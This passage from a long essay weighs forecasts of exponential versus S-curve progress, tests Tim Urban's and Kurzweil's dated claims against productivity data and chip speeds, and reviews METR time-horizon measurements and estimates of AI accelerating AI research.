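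So linear thinking fits many of the low forecasts, but it has not been shown to have caused them. That would take evidence that people with a stronger bias in the laboratory also make lower forecasts of technology, and that correcting the bias makes those forecasts more accurate. The COVID-19 studies come closest, but they concerned a disease whose growth rate people could read in the news.

### The S-curve objection

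Modis agreed with Kurzweil that extending straight lines is naive, and accused him of doing the same thing on logarithmic paper. Nothing in nature stays exponential, he argued. Real growth follows the logistic curve, or S-curve:

*X*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the date at which *X* reaches half the ceiling, and *r* sets the speed. The percentage growth rate is *r*(1 − *X*/*M*). It is still 99 percent of its original value when *X* is at 1 percent of the ceiling, and 90 percent when *X* is at 10 percent. This makes an early S-curve very hard to tell from an exponential. In his 2012 chapter, Modis calculated that the two differ by 15 percent only when *X* has reached 13 percent of the ceiling, and that is a small gap in noisy data.

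Modis therefore tried to find the ceiling in another way. Kurzweil had said that information technology was reaching its knee, so Modis looked at where the knee falls in growth processes whose ceilings he thought he knew. He put the knee for world population at 1950, when there were 2.5 billion people, or 28 percent of an expected ceiling of 9 billion. He put it at 10 percent of the ceiling for American oil production and at 3 percent for transistors on a chip. If a knee comes at 3 percent or later, the quantity can grow at most about thirtyfold afterward. Modis raised this to a hundredfold to be generous, and concluded that nothing Kurzweil described as at its knee could grow by more than that.

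The method has an obvious weakness, since an exponential has no knee and Modis had to pick each one by eye. The chip example is also circular, because its finding follows from a limit Modis assumed at the start. Gordon Moore, of Moore's law, had said that the industry would get through five more generations before it met its limits. Five generations, each a doubling, make a factor of 32, and one thirty-second is about 3 percent.

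Chips have since passed that limit. Intel's largest processor of 2006, an Itanium model called Montecito, had 1.72 billion transistors, and 32 times that is 55 billion. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion on two pieces of silicon, or 104 billion on each, which is about 60 times Montecito's count. The comparison is rough because these are different kinds of chip, but it favors Modis, since an ordinary desktop processor of 2006 had only about 0.3 billion. In 2012 he lowered his estimate of the remaining growth to less than eightfold, and chips passed that limit too. But if the count had doubled every two years from Montecito onward, it would have grown by a factor of 512 by 2024. By this measure, growth in transistor counts did slow, as he said it would, but much later and at a much higher level.

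His other predicted ceilings were no more accurate. Once cumulative oil production passes the midpoint of an S-curve, annual production has to keep falling, but American production more than doubled between 2008 and 2024 as companies learned to drill in shale. Modis also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to reach a ceiling of 33 percent in about ten years, then rise again once poorer countries had the infrastructure. By 2024, about two-thirds of the world's people were online.

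The simple form of the objection doesn't apply to Urban's essay, because he already describes progress as a series of S-curves. Modis replied that the series must itself fit inside a larger S-curve. The airspeed record, which Alexander uses as an example, followed this pattern. Propellers gave way to jets, and each generation of engine pushed the record higher until it stopped at about 3,500 kilometers per hour in 1976. Engineers could have built something faster, but nobody wanted to pay for it. A forecaster needs to know whether another curve will follow the present one, and can't tell that from the present curve's shape or from the certainty that there is some final limit.

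### A ceiling somewhere is not a slowdown now

Alexander's May 2026 essay argues against people who answer any graph of AI progress with the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, or S-curves. He agrees with the slogan but says the bend doesn't have to come at "the exact moment you're doing your analysis". He thinks anyone who says that AI will level off below some worrying point should either offer a model of what drives progress or explain why they don't use a sensible default.

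Alexander's favorite example of declaring a slowdown too early is a paper from a team at the Wharton business school. It came out in early 2026 and later appeared at a machine-learning conference as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The team fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found that the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, had already passed. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day, and that these continued the exponential trend. He shows the next model's result well above the team's curve.

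That was a clear failure for the simple S-curve, but the Wharton paper contains another model that the new releases couldn't refute. It treats an AI system's ability as the product of base ability, which comes from initial training, and reasoning ability, which later training adds. Each follows its own S-curve, so the product levels off once both have matured, unless a new component is added. This forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened, so it couldn't be tested until the second half of the year. The team acknowledged that it had judged its models on the same data it had used to fit them, and offered them as a plausible alternative rather than proof of a plateau.

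For trends that nobody understands, Alexander proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, the expectation that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. This is because an observer has probably not arrived right at the trend's start or end. If the observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in the trend's life, the chance that a trend *t* years old will last at least another *x* years is *t*/(*t* + *x*). Alexander dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, so *t* is 7. The chance of another seven years is therefore 50 percent, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, which matches his figure of 22 percent.

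Seven years is the median, but the average is infinite because the formula leaves a long tail, including a 10 percent chance that the trend continues for another 63 years. That isn't credible for a trend that needs ever more chips and electricity, and Alexander himself says that understanding the process is better than using the rule.

Alexander's estimate also depends heavily on the starting date, which he sets at the trend's last change of shape. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several curves on four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of a speed-up on three. The apparent cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and first came out in September 2024. If the speed-up counts as a change of shape, the trend was less than two years old when Alexander wrote, and the chance of another change within two years rises from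 22 percent to a little over half. That change could be a further speed-up.

In a follow-up, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander answers people who think that today's language models will level off and that AI will then need a new paradigm. He lists the discoveries behind current models, from the 1950s, 1967, 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024, and asks how large a further discovery would have to be. If one as large as the last two is enough, it might come soon. But lists like this tend to include more items from recent years than from earlier ones, a problem Modis noticed in his own milestones.

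Even a correct forecast of a ceiling may offer little comfort. Suppose Modis's most generous limit applied to METR's time horizon, leaving room for it to grow a hundredfold. With a doubling every seven months, exponential growth would reach that limit in just under four years. An S-curve would slow down and take longer, but models would still end up completing tasks a hundred times as long as those they complete now.

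"Think exponentially" is also incomplete advice unless it specifies which quantity is growing. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares two graphs of the same period of AI progress. Progress is a shallow straight line on Epoch AI's index and curves upward on METR's time horizon. A person who extends the first graph in a straight line and a person who extends the second exponentially may be making the same forecast. People have also fitted other curves to METR's data, including the Wharton S-curve and a hyperbola that becomes infinite in the near future, though *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model* disputes the hyperbolic fit.

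To choose between such curves, a forecaster needs to know what is causing the growth. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* suggests that some of the rise in METR's measure might come from running models for longer, once they are reliable enough to benefit from it. In that case the forecast depends on how much more computing time companies can afford, which forecasters can estimate from budgets and chip prices.

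## Has progress followed the curve?

Urban's essay compares recent decades with earlier ones and makes claims about particular years, some of which have now passed. Its claims have a mixed record for technology as a whole and a much better one for AI.

### Technology as a whole

The *Back to the Future* example depends on the claim that far more changed between 1985 and 2015 than between 1955 and 1985. Muehlhauser answered that whether this is true depends on what Urban means by "rate of advancement", since it might be true of information technology and false of most other fields, such as energy and transport. An airliner in 2015 flew no faster than one in 1960. Muehlhauser also thought that most of the essay didn't depend on the answer. He is right about the part on AI, because AI could speed up while everything else slowed down. But the vertical axis of Urban's drawing is human progress,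 so a slowdown in most technologies would count against the drawing.

The economist Robert Gordon made the most detailed case for a slowdown in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He used total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labor and capital don't explain, as a rough measure of innovation. It grew by 1.89 percent a year in the United States from 1920 to 1970 and by 0.57 percent from 1970 to 1994. The rate rose to 1.03 percent during the internet boom, then fell to 0.40 percent from 2004 to 2014. Gordon's explanation is that electricity, running water and the car changed almost every part of daily life, and that such changes can happen only once.

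Gordon's averages allow a rough test of Urban's comparison. By those averages, total factor productivity grew about 1.2 percent a year between 1955 and 1985, and about 0.7 percent a year between 1985 and 2015. Urban could reply that a smaller percentage of a larger total can still be more change, which is true for output per hour of work. By Gordon's figures, it grew 2.82 percent a year before 1970 and 1.62 percent afterward, so an hour of work that produced $100 worth of goods in 1955 produced about $193 worth in 1985 and $313 worth in 2015. The second gain is larger, at $120 against $93. For total factor productivity, however, the absolute gain also shrank, from about 44 points to 32 on a scale where 1955 is 100.

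Tyler Cowen, another economist, looked at family incomes in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). After inflation, the median American family's income more than doubled between 1947 and 1973, then rose by less than 22 percent over the next 31 years. Median income is weaker evidence about technology, because it also depends on how income is distributed.

In a 2005 paper, the physicist Jonathan Huebner counted more than 7,000 innovations listed in a reference book and divided the number per year by world population. The rate per person peaked in 1873, and by 2005 it had fallen to its 1600 level of about seven innovations a year for every billion people. He expected it to fall to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024. But there were about twelve times as many people in 2005 as in 1600, so the same rate per person meant about twelve times as many innovations a year. Huebner's count also depends on what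 the book's editors thought worth including, as Modis's milestones did.

The economist Paul Krugman offered a time-travel test that gives the opposite result from Urban's. A cook from the 1990s could easily make dinner in a 1950s kitchen, which already had a refrigerator, a modern stove and hot running water. A cook from the 1950s would have much more trouble in a 1910s kitchen, with its icebox and coal range. Like Urban, Krugman keeps the length of the trip fixed and changes the starting point. His result differs because he compares kitchens rather than phones.

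The usual reply to the economists is that productivity statistics miss much of what has changed. They mostly record what people pay for, so a free map or encyclopedia hardly counts. When Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up search engines for a year, the median answer was about $17,500. Multiplied by the number of American adults, that comes to more than $4 trillion a year. Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that the productivity slowdown after 2004 was costing the country about $3 trillion a year, so the missing value looks large enough to cover that loss.

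However, the statistics also missed most of the value of earlier inventions. Nobody asked families in 1950 what they would want in return for a year without running water or antibiotics. The reply works only if the statistics miss more now than they used to. Syverson found reasons to doubt that they do. Productivity slowed in dozens of countries, and it didn't slow more in those that used digital technology most.

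The latest figures don't show an acceleration either. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026) reported that output per hour had risen 2.1 percent in a year. That is faster than the roughly 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, but slower than the average of about 2.8 percent in the postwar decades. One year's figure is also weak evidence about the effect of a new technology, since businesses can take decades to reorganize around one.

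### The essay's dated claims

Urban repeats Kurzweil's claims that the years from 2000 to 2014 brought as much progress as the whole 20th century, and that the next seven would do so again. Progress has no unit, so any test of these claims depends on the measure used in its place. The first claim holds easily for computing speed, because anything that doubles every two years adds more in fourteen years than in all its earlier history. It fails for output per hour, which by Gordon's averages rose about ninefold in the United States over the 20th century and about another 30 percent between 2000 and 2014. Even in absolute terms, the later gain was only about a third of the earlier one.

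Urban's forecast that $1,000 would buy a brain-speed computer by 2025 is much easier to check. In the version on Gizmodo Australia, he puts the 2015 figure at about 10 trillion calculations per second, a thousandth of the target. That figure was about right, since Nvidia's Titan X graphics card, released in March 2015 at $999, performed about 6.6 trillion standard 32-bit operations per second. The RTX 5080, which Nvidia launched at the same price in January 2025, performs 56 trillion.

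The speed rose eight- or ninefold in a decade, not the thousandfold Urban expected, and ended at about 1/180 of the target. The most favorable figure is Nvidia's advertised rate for 4-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but good enough for running many AI models. That rate is 1.8 quadrillion, still less than a fifth of the target.

The miss mattered less than Urban's argument suggests. AI companies run their models on large numbers of chips in data centers and sell access, so nobody needs a brain-speed computer at home. As Urban noted, Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that cost $390 million, had already passed his figure for the brain by 2015. Muehlhauser had also pointed out that a machine might not need as much computing power as a brain, just as a plane doesn't need to be built like a bird.

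The claim that a new Die Progress Unit will pass by 2030 is the hardest to judge, and four years remain. Someone from 2015 would probably be astonished to talk with a computer that can write working software. But the man from 1500 survived his trip to 1750 because everyday life was still familiar, and most of the streets, homes and airports of 2026 would be familiar to someone from 2015.

The S-curves reconcile the lull Urban saw between 2008 and 2015 with his general theory, but not with Kurzweil's dates. If progress doubled steadily every ten years, about 55 percent of the progress made between 2000 and 2014 should have come after the start of 2008. Yet Urban reports a century's worth of progress in those fourteen years and calls most of the second half a lull. His guess that a new spurt was coming held up well for AI. A computer program beat one of the world's best players at the board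 game Go in March 2016, and ChatGPT came out in 2022.

### Measuring AI by the length of a task

For AI, the nearest thing to Urban's drawing with numbers on it is METR's graph of time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its staff make it. They pay skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long each successful attempt takes. Then they run an AI model six times on every task and fit a curve to the results. The curve has the form

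*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human time *t*, and *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is always shorter. If *β* is 1, for example, it is a quarter of *h*.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the 50 percent horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours that November, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The forecast it discusses had a median of 24 hours for the end of the year.

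The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks in the set were long enough to challenge the model, even though METR (2026) had raised the number that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". MIT Technology Review puts the doubling time at four months, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

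The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A consistent error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. That makes sense, because multiplying an exponential by a constant doesn't change how fast it doubles.

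But equal multiples may not be equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each multiple of human time. For AI, tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth on the graph was easy to achieve, and the later growth was harder than it looks.

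People often misread what the horizon means. Sydney Von Arx of METR told MIT Technology Review that there were "a bunch of ways that people are reading too much into the graph". Thompson (2026) quoted the remark in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* and warned that a chart loses precision as it becomes a meme, but he also called AI's technical progress incredible.

The hours in a model's time horizon measure how long a task takes a human. A model with an eight-hour horizon doesn't work alone for eight hours, because METR says that AI is usually several times faster when it succeeds. METR also compares its eight-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time without knowing the project, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model can do a day of anybody's job. Success varies even within the measured range. On tasks that took humans between 90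 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Most of METR's tasks also have answers a computer can check, and models do worse where success takes judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The best recent models were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

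In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the METR trend with data OpenAI and Google have published on how models perform on work inside the companies. He estimated each model's horizon from its score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. At 80 percent success, his estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

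This is a strong reason not to read METR's hours as hours of office work, but the size of the gap may be misleading. If a fifth of the jobs employees give a model are impossible for reasons unrelated to length, the model can't reach 80 percent success at any length. METR (2026) pointed out that, for the same reason, if 2 percent of test tasks are broken, every model's 99 percent horizon comes out as zero.

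### Is AI progress speeding up?

Urban's self-improving machine requires a growth rate that rises over time. If time horizons double every four months for years, progress is fast, but its growth rate is constant.

A fast rise in a test score is weak evidence that AI progress is exponential. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of unfamiliar game-like environments, in March 2026, the best models scored under 1 percent, while humans could solve every environment. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. But a score that starts near zero and can't pass 100 has to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, whatever the pace of AI research.

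METR's doubling times are better evidence. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put them at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January 2026 revision, found growth of about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, but they can't keep doing that once it makes up a large share of their computing budget. Epoch AI cautioned that the speed-up it had found was mostly in programming and mathematics, where this kind of training works best.

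Some models have since beaten even exponential forecasts. Using data up to April 2026, one team predicted that models working without written reasoning would reach a time horizon of more than seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The same team's *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* already puts that model's horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, though the model was close to the top of what the tasks could measure.

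Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of whether AI is speeding up its progress. In October 2026, it reported no significant speed-up (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. It attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment. In November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

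Kavukcuoglu's remark about the cause of the progress and the October report about its speed could both be true. If new ideas get harder to find, a lab might need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate.

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their central estimate was that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

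That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

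The old problem of the y-axis also applies to this estimate, which uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. "Twice as fast" has a definite meaning only if each point on the index is an equal step in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI has that property.

If the doubling is real, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through more computing power for training and through better methods, and only the improvement in methods has sped up. If computing power accounts for a share *s* of ordinary progress and keeps growing as before, methods must improve (2 − *s*)/(1 − *s*) times as fast to double the total rate of progress.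 That is 2.5 times if *s* is a third and 3 times if *s* is a half, which matches Cotra's range.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, the pace of research depends on the square root of each, so tripling the pace without more computing power takes nine times the labor. Cotra also considers a smaller speed-up, which gives a range of four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve, but people are often poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

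METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a controlled experiment, gives a smaller number for a narrower question. Participants tried to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out about four months later. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

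The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts earlier on 10 November 2026 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of an estimate that AI was speeding up research at one lab. It now gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In 2015 Urban cited surveys with a median date of 2040 for human-level AI, and Muehlhauser recommended 2050 instead, the median among the most-cited AI researchers.
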